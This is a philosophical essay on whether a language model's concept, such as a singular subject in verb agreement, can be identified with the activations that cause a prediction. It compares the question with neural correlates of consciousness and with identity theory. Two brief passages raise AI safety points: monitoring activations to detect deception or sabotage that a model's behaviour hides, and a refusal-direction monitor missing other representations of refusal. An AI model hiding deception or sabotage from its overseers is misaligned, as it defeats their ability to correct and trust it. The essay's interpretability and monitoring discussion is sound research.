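# Neural correlates of a learned concept: can a concept in a network be identified with the activations that cause a prediction?

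## Concepts, activations and predictions

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps. Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and compute a probability for every possible next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside such networks, often describe their findings in terms used for minds. They say, for example, that a network "has" the concept of a dog or of a plural noun, and that the concept is some collection of internal numbers that helped to produce the output.

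### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rare ones. "The man with the children" becomes five tokens. The model then looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token in a stored table. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) explains step by step how Pythia-70m, a small open model, works. Pythia-70m's table covers 50,304 tokens, and each list holds 512 numbers.

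The lists then pass through a stack of layers, six of them in Pythia-70m. Each layer computes something from the lists it receives and adds the result to them. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the list *h* after layer ℓ is

*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so the list for "children" can include information about "man" only because of attention. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It computes weighted sums of the numbers in the token's list, passes them through a function that damps some and lets others through, and combines the results. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's list with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary. Closer matches get higher scores, and a last step turns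 the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The model's computation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the numbers in the stored tables, the attention steps and the MLPs. Training adjusts them gradually to reduce the model's prediction errors, and after training they stay the same for any input text. Activations are the values that the layers compute from that text. They differ from one input to the next and last only as long as the computation.

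An activation vector is the list of activations that one layer computes for one input. A layer in a language model computes such a list for each token, so identifying a single vector for a sentence also requires choosing a token, often the last. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, writes *h*(*s*) for the activation vector of a sentence *s*, and *h*(*D*) for the pattern of activations, which is the set of these vectors over a range of sentences *D*. She then divides the network at the chosen layer into an upstream system, which computes *h*(*s*) from the sentence, and a downstream system, which computes the output from *h*(*s*). In the simplest case the downstream system has no other input, so the sentence affects the output only through *h*(*s*).

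### The verb after "The man with the children"

Harding uses the example "The man with the children [MASK] at us", in which BERT, a model that fills gaps, has to supply the verb. Similarly, a model that works from left to right should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave" after "The man with the children". The verb has to agree with its subject, "man", but the nearest noun, "children", is plural, so a program that went by the nearest noun would choose "wave". Choosing correctly seems to require the concept of a singular subject.

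In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) state that any solution to subject-verb agreement must at least register the subject's number, carry it to the position of the prediction, and favour the matching verb form there. They tracked ten training runs of one Pythia model and one run of the larger pythia-1b, testing them on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A model got a pair right only if it preferred "is" after the first and "are" after the second.

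The strict scoring matters because, at the earliest stages measured, the models preferred singular verbs after every subject. Such a model would get "The man with the children" right without any sensitivity to what the subject was. One correct answer therefore doesn't show that a prediction needed the concept; the model must also switch to "wave" when "man" becomes "men". The model pythia-1b did this on 99.0% of the pairs by step 2,000, within the first 2% of its training, and on 94.8% at the end. The remaining errors came from sentences in which the noun nearer the verb differs in number from the subject, as "children" differs from "man".

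Solinsky and Pakhomov sketch how the grammatical number of "man" might reach the last token in a similar phrase, "The man I saw yesterday". The stored list for "man" already includes some mark of the singular. In a later layer, attention links the last token to the subject and copies a version of the mark into the last token's list. The copy stays there until the end, where it raises the scores of "is", "says" and other singular verbs.

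When they searched Pythia-70m for these marks, they found that number does pass from the subject to the last token, but it was mostly plural number, not singular as in the sketch. Plural nouns carried plural marks. Singular nouns carried no singular mark that affected the verb, except in one set of long sentences. The network produced singular verbs by default, and a plural subject suppressed that default. Results were much the same in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, though Llama had one singular mark. On this evidence, the network has something closer to a concept of a plural subject than a concept of a singular one. One of the plural marks in Pythia-70m responds most strongly to plural nouns for people, including "children". If the network predicts "waves" in the running example, that is presumably because this mark stays at "children" and no plural mark arrives from "man".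 It would then be hard to identify the concept of a singular subject with an activation, because the prediction would depend on the absence of a plural mark.

### Neurons and directions

The simplest candidate for a "mark" is a neuron, a single unit in a layer, whose activation is one number in the layer's list of activations. Some neurons are good candidates. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) describes a neuron in a middle layer of a Gemma model, number 2069, that promotes plural verb forms when its activation is positive and singular ones when it is negative, in both Spanish and English. Many other neurons respond to several things with no evident connection. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention an image classifier in which the same neuron responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars.

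For this reason, researchers often look for directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, computed by multiplying each entry of the activation vector by a fixed number and adding up the products. Solinsky and Pakhomov give a toy case. A network with three neurons might encode "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1), so that the second neuron is the singular neuron. Rewriting the network in other coordinates might turn "singular" into (1.5, 7, 4), spread over all three neurons, without changing the outputs, provided that no nonlinear step intervenes. The rewritten network still has a direction for "singular", although no single neuron encodes it.

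Real models seem to have such directions for agreement. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trace neuron 2069's signal to a single attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer), which adds the subject's number along one such direction. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) found a single direction that governs agreement in each of six language models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to a version of Qwen2.5 (32 billion). When he reversed the activations along that direction while a model processed "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

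### Concept, vehicle and content

A concept is a lasting capacity to sort things, or to treat them, as being of one kind, so none of these quantities is a concept merely because it is present. A person who has the concept of a singular subject treats "she", "the man with the children" and "the key to the cabinets" alike when choosing verb forms, and keeps that ability over time. Choosing "waves" on one occasion is a use of that capacity.

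Definitions within the field tend to be looser. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", which leaves open whether the unit is a capacity, a state or a meaning. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, come closer to treating a concept as a capacity. They say a network has something like a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge when it connects the bridge's name, descriptions of it in many languages and photographs of it to one internal feature. They add that the activations make it evident that a network has such a feature, but the weights and biases encode it. (Biases, like weights, are trained numbers; they set how much input a neuron needs before it responds.) Only the weights and biases remain between inputs.

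The word "feature" is also ambiguous. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from two influential interpretability papers in which a feature is sometimes something inside the network, such as a curve detector, and sometimes something in the picture, such as a curve. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. In the running example, the content is that the subject is singular, and the vehicle, if there is one, is somewhere among the activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that vehicles and contents need to be studied separately. Researchers can ask which contents a model represents at all (the number of the subject, or only of the nearest noun?), and they can ask which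 neurons or directions carry a given content.

The answers need not match one to one, because one vehicle can carry several contents. Harding notes that the same activations might carry both the grammatical number of the nouns and the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. She also argues that the natural vehicle is the pattern *h*(*D*), not the single vector *h*(*s*). A message carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, and a list of 512 numbers carries no information about grammatical number or anything else without other lists to compare it with.

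"Representation" has two uses, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In machine learning, the word often covers any intermediate activation. In that sense, it is trivially true that every network has representations of every sentence it processes. For philosophers and cognitive scientists, a state represents something if it stands for that thing and thereby explains what the system does. Harding distinguishes this second use by the claim it supports, that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. Williams and colleagues suspect that people chose the loose term because they took the activations to be representations in the strict sense too. The activations may well be, but this has to be shown case by case. Harding requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the system uses this information, and that the activations could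 in principle misrepresent the property. The existence of an activation vector does not establish any of these conditions.

### The claim

When researchers point at activations and call them a concept, they identify **the network's concept C with the set of activations that cause a prediction that needs C**. In the running example, the concept of a singular subject is then whatever activations make "waves" more probable than "wave" after "The man with the children".

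The claim that a concept is the set of activations that cause a prediction has an obvious model in brain science, where researchers look for the neural correlate of a mental state, roughly the smallest neural system whose state suffices for it. But the claim is one of identity, which is stronger than correlation. Yao and colleagues offer about as good a candidate for the set of activations as anyone has. In the finished pythia-1b, ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the point of prediction carry most of the signal for subject-verb agreement. Early in training, two other heads carried nearly all of it. By step 18,000 a third head had become the most important, though the model remained good at agreement throughout. If the concept is the activations, pythia-1b exchanged one concept for another partway through training, and its performance on agreement hardly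 changed. If the concept is the capacity to make verbs agree with their subjects, the model kept the same concept and came to use different components for it. The second description seems more natural, at least at first sight.

Researchers still have reasons to want the identity to hold. If a concept is a set of activations, they can find it by searching the network for them. They can also edit it, as Schiffman did with number and Anthropic did with a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when that feature was amplified, the model answered a question about the most caloric food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." Researchers can also monitor the concept, which is the use with the highest practical stakes. Williams and colleagues describe the hope that internal representations will reveal deception or sabotage that a model's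 outward behaviour hides.

A monitor of that kind relies on the activations occurring whenever the concept is at work, and only then. Otherwise it will miss cases or raise false alarms. Successful editing does not fully support either condition. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers have found one direction in the activations that steers a model towards or away from declining a request. The model may still represent refusal in other layers and in other forms that nobody has yet identified, and a monitor watching only that direction would miss them.

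## What a neural correlate is in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long looked for brain activity that occurs when a person has a certain experience, and only then. They call it a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC). Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, credits Francis Crick's book *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994) with spreading the term. Crick hoped to be able to say that a person sees red if and only if certain neurons behave in a certain way. Most researchers now use a weaker definition from the philosopher David Chalmers.

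### Chalmers's definition

In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2000) starts from a 1998 conference programme that described a correlate as a brain system "whose activity correlates directly with states of conscious experience". He then asks which states this covers and what it means for activity to correlate directly with them.

A neural correlate of being conscious would be a system with two relevant states, one for being conscious and one for not being conscious. Proposals of this kind tend to focus on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Most research, though, concerns the contents of consciousness, such as seeing a horizontal line or hearing a certain pitch. A correlate of the concept of a singular subject would be closer to this kind. Chalmers adds that a correlate of a content has to represent that content, so a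 correlate of seeing a horizontal line has to represent a horizontal line, whereas any state of a system could serve as the correlate of dreaming. If the system's contents systematically match the contents of experience, researchers can use it to predict experiences they have not yet tested, which they could not do with a list of arbitrary brain states that happened to accompany particular experiences.

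Under Crick's "if and only if", a brain state directly correlates with an experience when it is both necessary and sufficient for that experience. Chalmers drops necessity because two separate systems might each be sufficient for pain, and it would be odd to deny that one of them is a correlate of pain just because the other exists. As further evidence against necessity, Fink notes that patients sometimes regain an experience after brain damage, and that nobody notices the death of a single neuron.

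Sufficiency alone is too weak a criterion, because the state of a whole brain suffices for anything its owner is feeling. Chalmers therefore requires a *minimal* system, one whose states suffice and which has no proper part whose states suffice. However, if a brain area represents the same content many times over, each small group of cells would be a minimal system by itself. He suggests counting such groups together as one correlate as long as their states always occur together.

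Sufficiency, like correlation, holds over a range of cases, so it makes no sense to say that a brain state suffices for an experience on one occasion. Chalmers considers five candidates for that range.

| Cases in which the correlation must hold | Chalmers's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every case the laws of nature allow | Too strict | A piece of cortex in a jar would presumably have no experiences, whatever its state |
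| A normal brain in ordinary surroundings | Too lax | The retina and every later stage of vision normally agree, so all of them might count |
| A normal brain with unusual inputs | Reasonable | Odd images can separate stages that normally agree |
| A normal brain with limited stimulation | Reasonable | An electrode or magnetic pulse can activate one stage without the stage before it |
| A damaged brain | Better left out | Damage can change which system is the correlate |

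Neuroscientists distinguish between the total correlate of an experience and its core correlate. The total correlate includes everything the experience physically requires, which may be a large part of the brain. Researchers are usually looking for the core correlate, which is the part that varies with the experience while the rest works normally in the background.

The most contentious of these choices is leaving out damaged brains, because neurologists have learned so much from them. If a surgeon cuts the connections just beyond a candidate system, the system may stay active while the experience disappears. This hardly shows that the system was not the correlate while the connections were intact. If such cases counted against a candidate, almost any candidate could be ruled out. Chalmers accepts lesion studies only as indirect evidence. One of his examples is the patient D.F., who could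 not consciously identify a vertical slot but could post an envelope through it. Her case suggests that the damaged pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain, matters more for conscious vision than the pathway that guides her hand.

A neural correlate of consciousness is a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness so that, under conditions *C*, each state of the system is sufficient for the corresponding conscious state. Chalmers proposes that *C* be normal brain function, with unusual inputs and limited stimulation allowed.

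### Binocular rivalry in monkeys

When each eye is shown a different picture, a person usually sees one picture for a few seconds, then the other, then the first again. This is called binocular rivalry. It helps in the search for correlates because the experience changes while the pictures stay the same. *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* (Noë and Thompson, 2004) describes in detail three experiments in which Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues used binocular rivalry with macaques.

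Logothetis and Schall (1989) recorded from neurons in MT, a cortical area that responds to movement. They trained a monkey to move its eyes left or right to report whether a grating seemed to drift up or down. They found each neuron's preferred direction, then showed an upward grating to one eye and a downward grating to the other. Only 22% of the neurons changed their firing with the monkey's report. Half of those fired when the monkey reported their preferred direction, and the other half fired when it reported the opposite direction.

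Leopold and Logothetis (1996) recorded neurons in V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex, and in V4, a later area. They used still gratings at right angles to each other and recorded over several alternations in perception. The activity of about a third of the neurons changed with the reported perception, with a larger share in V4 than in V1 and V2.

The clearest result came from the inferior temporal cortex and a neighbouring region, where neurons respond to whole objects. Sheinberg and Logothetis (1997) taught monkeys to pull a left lever when they saw a sunburst pattern and a right lever when they saw other pictures, such as apes, butterflies and man-made objects. For each neuron, they found a picture that made it fire, such as a butterfly, and showed that picture to one eye and the sunburst to the other. Ninety percent of the neurons fired vigorously when the monkey reported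 seeing the neuron's picture and almost stopped when it reported the sunburst, although the picture was still in front of one eye.

The early areas probably follow the stimulus because cells in V1 respond to simple features in a small patch of the visual field. When one eye gets a horizontal grating and the other a vertical one, both features are present, and many cells tuned to each fire whichever grating the monkey reports. Sheinberg and Logothetis suggested that the temporal neurons follow the percept because they belong to a later stage, after the brain has resolved the conflict. They proposed that the mixed responses in MT and V4 may come from grouping and separating parts of the image, a process that conflicting pictures disturb.

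Chalmers concludes that V1 is unlikely to be a correlate of what the monkey sees and that the inferior temporal cortex is a natural candidate, though the correlate might lie further along. That seems a fair reading if "V1 follows the stimulus" means that most of the recorded cells in V1 do. Logothetis stressed that a significant minority of neurons follow the percept even in V1 and V2, and he thought visual awareness involves the entire visual pathway.

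The contrast between early and late areas looks less sharp with other methods. *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network* notes that in functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, activity in human V1 also follows the percept. *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* lists signals that follow the percept even in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, where recordings from single neurons in monkeys had found none.

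All these results also depend on taking a lever pull as a sign of experience. Chalmers (1998) points out in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* that there is no "consciousness meter", so every experiment needs a principle that links behaviour to experience, and the experiment cannot test that principle. Chalmers's own principle is that information is conscious when it is directly available for controlling many kinds of behaviour. If a monkey could press a bar when a red light came on but could do nothing else with the information, we would suspect an unconscious reflex. Researchers who use this principle assume that consciousness goes with availability, then find by experiment which neural process goes with availability. A mistake in the assumption would carry over to every correlate found in this way.

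### Prerequisites, consequences, constituents and difference-makers

Even if the lever pulls are reliable, neural activity that rises and falls with an experience may play different roles in producing it. Logothetis asked whether neurons that respond only when an animal perceives a stimulus actually mediate the experience. He thought his data favoured the view that they do, but he could not prove it.

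de Graaf and Sack (2014), in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, call anything that covaries with experience in an experiment an "empirical" correlate, and they distinguish three roles that it could have. A *prerequisite* is activity that has to occur, in the given experiment, for the experience to arise, but that is not what the experience directly depends on. If the later activity could somehow arise without it, the experience would be the same. V1 may be an example. People with damage there can lose conscious vision while still guessing correctly about what is in front of them, yet Crick and Koch argued that the true correlate lies elsewhere. A *consequence* is activity that follows the experience. If pictures of beaches always remind someone of a lost friend, the brain activity behind those memories will correlate perfectly with that person's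 seeing a beach. What remains is the *substrate*, the activity on which the experience directly depends, and de Graaf and Sack equate this with Chalmers's correlate.

Chalmers's definition does not exclude consequences as easily as this suggests. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* describes consequences as sufficient but not necessary for perception. If the beach memories arise only when the person sees a beach, their presence guarantees that the person is seeing one. Excluding them takes an intervention, so it is important that Chalmers's definition includes cases of brain stimulation. If an electrode could set off the memory activity without the person seeing a beach, the activity would not be sufficient.

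A *constituent* of an experience is part of what the experience consists of, as clay is what a statue consists of. Kozuch and Kriegel, in *Correlation, causation, constitution*, give three possible explanations of a perfect correlation between an experience and a neural property: the two are identical, the neural property constitutes the experience, or it causes the experience. All three may well predict the same observations. Identity is the simplest explanation because it leaves only one thing to account for, but it is also the strongest claim. If different neural properties can realise the same experience, many philosophers would reject identity and keep constitution. *The correlation/constitution distinction problem* addresses the narrower task of telling constituents from other correlates. It proposes that inhibiting and stimulating brain activity in combination might identify some,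 but not all, of the constituents of consciousness.

Klein, Hohwy and Bayne, in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, would rather look for *difference-makers*, variables whose settings have systematic effects on consciousness. A difference-maker need not be sufficient for its effect. Turning a thermostat's dial changes a room's temperature in a regular way, but only if the boiler works. Klein and colleagues object that the search for correlates presupposes a model of consciousness that they name after Lite-Brite, a toy in which separate coloured pegs make up a glowing picture. Looking for difference-makers avoids having to find a sufficient system for each component of an experience, but it leaves open whether a particular difference-maker is part of the experience or only one of its causes.

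### Whether the contents match

For a neural correlate of the contents of experience, Chalmers required that the neural system represent what the subject experiences. Noë and Thompson call this the matching-content doctrine and argue that the rivalry experiments give it no support. Their argument depends on the difference between agreeing in content and matching in content, which means having the same content. A photograph of birds crossing a blue sky agrees with the sentence "several birds are flying across a sunny blue sky", but it doesn't match the sentence, because it also shows a particular shade of blue and arrangement of birds that the sentence doesn't specify.

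Noë and Thompson argue that the neurons in the rivalry experiments relate to the monkey's experience roughly as the sentence relates to the photograph. Researchers take a neuron to represent a vertical line because it fires more when such a line appears in its receptive field, the patch of the scene to which it responds. But someone who sees a vertical line sees it against a background and at some place relative to their own body. Noë and Thompson doubt that any collection of neurons with receptive fields could represent all this, because neurons, unlike animals, have no point of view. They think that linking the neurons by synchronised firing would not help, since some experiments found such synchrony in anaesthetised animals, which presumably were not seeing anything.

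They also question whether a neuron has a content of its own to be matched. In the first two rivalry studies, some cells preferred a certain direction or orientation while the monkey did the task, but showed no preference when the experimenters mapped the cells' receptive fields in the usual way, with the monkey staring at a spot.

Chalmers had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism. He argues that matching content does not require resemblance, since a neural representation of a square need not be square. He also argues that because people can report and act on what they experience, the brain must represent it somewhere, at some level of abstraction. This gives a reason to expect a match but does not show where it is, and Chalmers grants that the system might turn out to be too spread out to count as a particular piece of the brain. Noë and Thompson seem to be right that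 the experiments show only agreement. Their stronger claim, that a match is impossible, is less secure because their argument is about content defined by receptive fields, which Chalmers used only as a rough guide.

Kozuch and Kriegel keep the requirement of a match but argue that researchers should use it differently. A match is weak evidence, because several systems may match the same experience and perhaps only one of them is its basis. In an experiment by Tong and colleagues, people saw a face with one eye and a house with the other, and a brain area specialised for faces became more active whenever they experienced the face, but another area could have done the same. But a mismatch can rule a system out. Zeki showed monkeys a patchwork of coloured rectangles under red light. A tan rectangle still looks tan to people in such light, and presumably to monkeys, but cells in V1 that prefer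 red light fired more. If those cells represented red while the monkey saw tan, V1 is not the basis of its colour experience.

Kozuch and Kriegel therefore recommend eliminating candidates until one is left. But this method needs a fairly relaxed standard of matching. Under Noë and Thompson's standard, every system with receptive-field content mismatches every experience, so the method would eliminate every such system.

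### Gaps in the definition

Fink accepts most of Chalmers's reasoning but thinks the result is not what researchers want. His first complaint is that the definition makes a *system* the correlate, and a system exists whether or not it is in the relevant state. Someone who has never eaten jackfruit may have a brain system with a state that would suffice for tasting it. Under the definition, that person has a neural correlate of an experience that never happens. The system correlates with the capacity for the experience, whereas an anaesthetist wants to know whether the patient is in pain now. (A concept differs from one use of it in much the same way.) Fink notes that the definition is easy to fix by calling the state, rather than the system, the correlate.

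His other complaints are harder to fix, and they all arise because the definition does not require a correlate to be necessary for the experience. If a brain state is only sufficient for pain, a patient who lacks it might still feel pain because of some other state. The definition also allows an experience to have any number of correlates, although scientists speak of *the* correlate.

It also keeps rival theories from conflicting. One theory holds that consciousness depends on recurrent processing, in which later stages of processing in the brain send signals back to earlier ones. Another holds that it depends on integrated information, a measure of how much information a system's parts generate together beyond what they generate separately. Fink describes systems that have one property without the other. Finding that such a system was conscious would confirm one theory without refuting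 the other, since each property could be sufficient.

If a correlate need not be necessary for an experience, the experience might have two correlates. This counts against one of Chalmers's own tests. He says that if stimulating an area beyond the inferior temporal cortex produced the experience while the inferior temporal cortex was quiet, the inferior temporal cortex would probably not be the correlate.

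Fink restores necessity by applying it to types of brain event instead of individual events. No single event is necessary for pain, but all the events that suffice for pain, and no others, share some feature, and an event must have this feature to be a correlate of pain. A theory can then be wrong about the feature, and a patient in whom it is absent is not in pain, at least as far as neural causes go. This assumes that such a shared feature exists. Fink admits that it may not, or that it may be too complicated for anyone to find.

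Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, address a different gap, the meaning of "sufficient". Being a bachelor is *logically* sufficient for being unmarried, which we can know without an experiment. If brain states were logically sufficient for experiences, researchers could in principle deduce the experience from the brain state without asking the subject, but they don't work this way. *Metaphysical* sufficiency would mean that the nature of the brain state makes the experience unavoidable. Using "sufficient" in this sense would settle by definition the dispute about whether there could be "zombies", beings physically identical to us but without experience.

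Owen and Guta therefore settle on *physical* sufficiency, which means that under the laws of nature the brain state is enough for the experience to occur, as a temperature of zero degrees Celsius is enough for water to freeze. This definition fits laboratory practice and is neutral between theories of mind. Physical sufficiency is also a much weaker relation than identity. If an experience *is* a brain state, that state could not exist without the experience under any laws, and no finding about physical sufficiency shows that.

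### What data can establish

In *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, Kleiner (2025) asks what a researcher could prove from Chalmers's definition and a set of measurements. Each pair (*s*, *e*) in his data set *D* records that a brain system was in state *s* while the subject was in conscious state *e*. One of the conscious states is "none of the others", so exactly one applies at any time.

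For a given system, let *B*(*e*) be the set of its states that the data pair with *e*. Sufficiency fails for a state as soon as it turns up with the wrong experience. The states that can still be sufficient for *e* are therefore

*S*(*e*) = { *s* : *s* is not in *B*(*e*′) for any *e*′ other than *e* }.

A system remains a candidate if each of its states belongs to some *S*(*e*) and at least one state can be sufficient for an experience other than "none of the others".

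In a simplified version of the rivalry experiment, we describe V1 by which of its cells are active. Suppose its horizontal and vertical cells are both active once when the monkey sees a horizontal grating and once when it sees a vertical one. That state is not sufficient for either experience, so V1, described this way, is ruled out as the correlate. If horizontal cells in the inferior temporal cortex are active only when the monkey sees the horizontal grating, and vertical cells only when it sees the vertical one, that area remains a candidate. The combination of the two areas also remains a candidate, which is why the definition requires minimality as well.

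Kleiner stresses the "can" in "can be sufficient". A state that never occurred in the experiment passes the test for every experience, because no data contradict it. He proves that further data can only remove candidates. Declaring the smallest remaining system the correlate would therefore be a mistake, because the next measurement might eliminate it and leave a larger one.

His main theorem gives a condition under which the step is justified. A system is of "full measure" if the data include every pairing that can occur between its states and conscious states. If a system is minimal among the remaining candidates and is of full measure, it is a neural correlate in Chalmers's sense. The researcher needs complete data only on that system, not on the rest of the brain. The result depends on which systems the study considers and how it describes their states, so a finer description of V1 could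 make it a candidate again.

Full measure is hard to achieve in an experiment. Every state of the system and every conscious state under study must appear in the data, and even then some of the possible pairings may be missing. One false pairing can eliminate a true correlate, and a missed pairing can leave a false correlate in place, so Kleiner adds statistical controls for both errors. Unlike many of the usual comparisons between seen and unseen stimuli, his method does not need stimuli at the edge of visibility.

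The search has produced many candidates, but Lepauvre and Melloni found no consensus when they reviewed twenty years of it in *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness*. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) reports converging evidence for networks towards the back of the cortex, but no agreement on the boundaries of the minimal system.

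## Whether a concept can be the activations that caused a prediction

To say that a network's concept *is* the activations behind a prediction is to claim more than sufficiency, and the claim needs an argument. Researchers rarely spell one out. For the running example it could go like this, where A stands for some of the activations and C for the concept of a singular subject:

1. On the input "The man with the children", activations A caused the network to prefer "waves".
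2. The network made this prediction by applying concept C.
3. Whatever plays the causal part of applying C is the concept C.

Therefore A is C.

David Lewis relied on a more careful version of the third premise in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), where he argued that experiences such as pain are physical states. In his view, an experience is defined by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. If some neural state turns out to have the causes and effects of pain, that neural state is pain. Lewis compared this to a bicycle lock. A lock is unlocked if it is in the state that setting the combination typically causes, and that typically lets the lock open at a gentle pull. Someone who takes the lock apart finds that setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs, which lets the lock open. So the alignment of the slots is the state of being unlocked, at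 least "for these locks".

Lewis also had to assume that physics can explain every physical event, because otherwise something non-physical might have the effects we attribute to pain. The matching assumption for a language model is beyond dispute, since arithmetic on weights and activations accounts for every output. If applying a concept affects a prediction, some part of that arithmetic produces the effect. The assumption is therefore more secure for networks than for brains, and any problem with the argument must lie in its three premises.

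### Why "waves" rather than "wave"

Far too many activations satisfy premise (1). Lewis's *Causal Explanation* starts from the observation that any event we might want to explain has a long and complicated causal history. The prediction "waves" has a long history even inside a small network. In Pythia-70m, the outputs of the six layers alone contain 15,360 activations for the five tokens (6 × 512 × 5). The last layer's outputs for the first four tokens have no effect on the prediction, because no later layer uses them, but the remaining 13,312 activations can all affect it. If A is everything that caused the prediction, then A is nearly the whole state of the network, and there is as much reason to identify it with the concept of a man or of a child as with the concept of a singular subject.

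Lewis distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones, and a contrastive question gives a more useful answer here. "Why did the network predict 'waves' rather than 'wave'?" sets aside whatever the two predictions have in common, such as the signals that make a verb likely at this point. What needs explaining is then a single number for each sentence *s*:

*d*(*s*) = score of "waves" − score of "wave"

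The relevant activations are those that make *d* positive after "The man with the children" rather than negative, as it would be after "The men with the children".

Other contrasts select other activations. Asking why the network preferred "waves" to "waved" would lead to signals about tense, which the argument can accept because tense is a different concept. But a single concept can also have several contrasts. The subject becomes plural if "man" changes to "men", and also if "The man" changes to "The man and the boy", which contains no plural noun. The activations that make the difference may differ between the two cases. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that a network has no single correct division into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it serves their purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. That is sensible for explanation,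 but it makes it harder to identify a concept with particular activations, because what a thing is does not depend on anyone's purpose.

A contrastive question can also have an answer that mentions no activation. If the network produces singular verbs by default, as Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70m, the only candidate for A may be the absence of a plural mark.

An activation that changes the prediction may still come before or after the network applies the concept. An activation marking "man" as singular affects the verb, but it is present before the network has worked out which noun is the subject. A raised score for "waves" comes after the network has worked this out. Both are causes of the prediction, but neither looks much like an application of the concept.

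### Right answers from the wrong rule

A network that makes every verb agree with the first noun in the sentence would predict "waves" after "The man with the children" and "wave" after "The men with the child", so it would pass the test of switching when the subject changes. Yet it has no concept of a subject, and it would get other sentences wrong, predicting "wave" after "Beside the children, the man" and "waves" after "The man's children".

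For this network, premise (1) could be true and premise (2) false. A specific set of activations would carry the grammatical number of the first noun to the verb. Studying those activations on the original sentence would not reveal the mistake, because the first noun in that sentence is the subject.

Better shortcuts are harder to detect. A network might make the verb agree with the first noun that has no preposition before it and no apostrophe after it, which works for both of the sentences above. This rule would still give the wrong verb after "What the men want", where the subject is the whole clause and the verb should be singular ("surprises us"). There is probably no exact point at which improved shortcuts become the concept, but premise (2) requires the network to have the concept.

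We usually judge whether a person understands a concept from a few examples. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this works. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways, so a short test can rule those out. Someone who can define a haiku accurately very likely understands what one is. The same test is much weaker evidence about a language model, because a model may misunderstand in ways that no person does. For example, a network could pass a test of grammatical agreement written for schoolchildren while following a rule that no child would think of.

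Beckmann and Queloz raise a further difficulty in their discussion of concept possession. A genuine concept can be applied correctly or incorrectly, by a standard fairly independent of what seems right to the individual using it. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude used the bridge's name for its own physical form. This was an error only because the feature has the function of representing the bridge. Activations picked out merely as the causes of an output have no such standard to meet, because activations cause wrong outputs as well as right ones.

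### Using a concept and having one

Premise (3) moves from applying C, which is an event, to C itself, which is a lasting capacity. When the network isn't processing text, it has weights but no activations. If we say that it has the concept of a singular subject, we mean that it has the concept then too, just as a sleeping person does. A lasts for a moment and C lasts for months, so A is not C, even if A is a perfect example of C being applied.

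The founders of the identity theory would probably have agreed. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place identified sensations and mental images with brain processes, but he excluded knowing, believing, understanding and remembering, which he thought were dispositions to behave. On his view, to understand an instruction is to be able to act appropriately in the appropriate circumstances. Having a concept seems to be a disposition too. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), Smart also distinguishes a disposition from its exercise. Saying "I love you", he writes, is part of the behaviour that exercises the disposition of loving someone, and is not normally a report of it.

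Lewis thought his method could extend to dispositions. He suggested treating a disposition as a state with its own causal role, and cited Quine's description of such states as "built-in, enduring structural traits". The lock's state of being unlocked is the alignment of its slots, but the lock also has a lasting disposition to open for only one combination. That disposition depends on where the slots lie on the discs, and the lock has it even while shut.

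A repaired premise (3) would therefore be that the concept C is whatever plays the causal role of *having* C. That role is played by a state that results from training and, given a suitable sentence, produces activations that favour the right verb. In a language model, this state consists of trained weights and biases. The repaired argument therefore no longer identifies the concept with the activations, and it brings back the problem with premise (1), because the weights that help with agreement also contribute to many other capacities.

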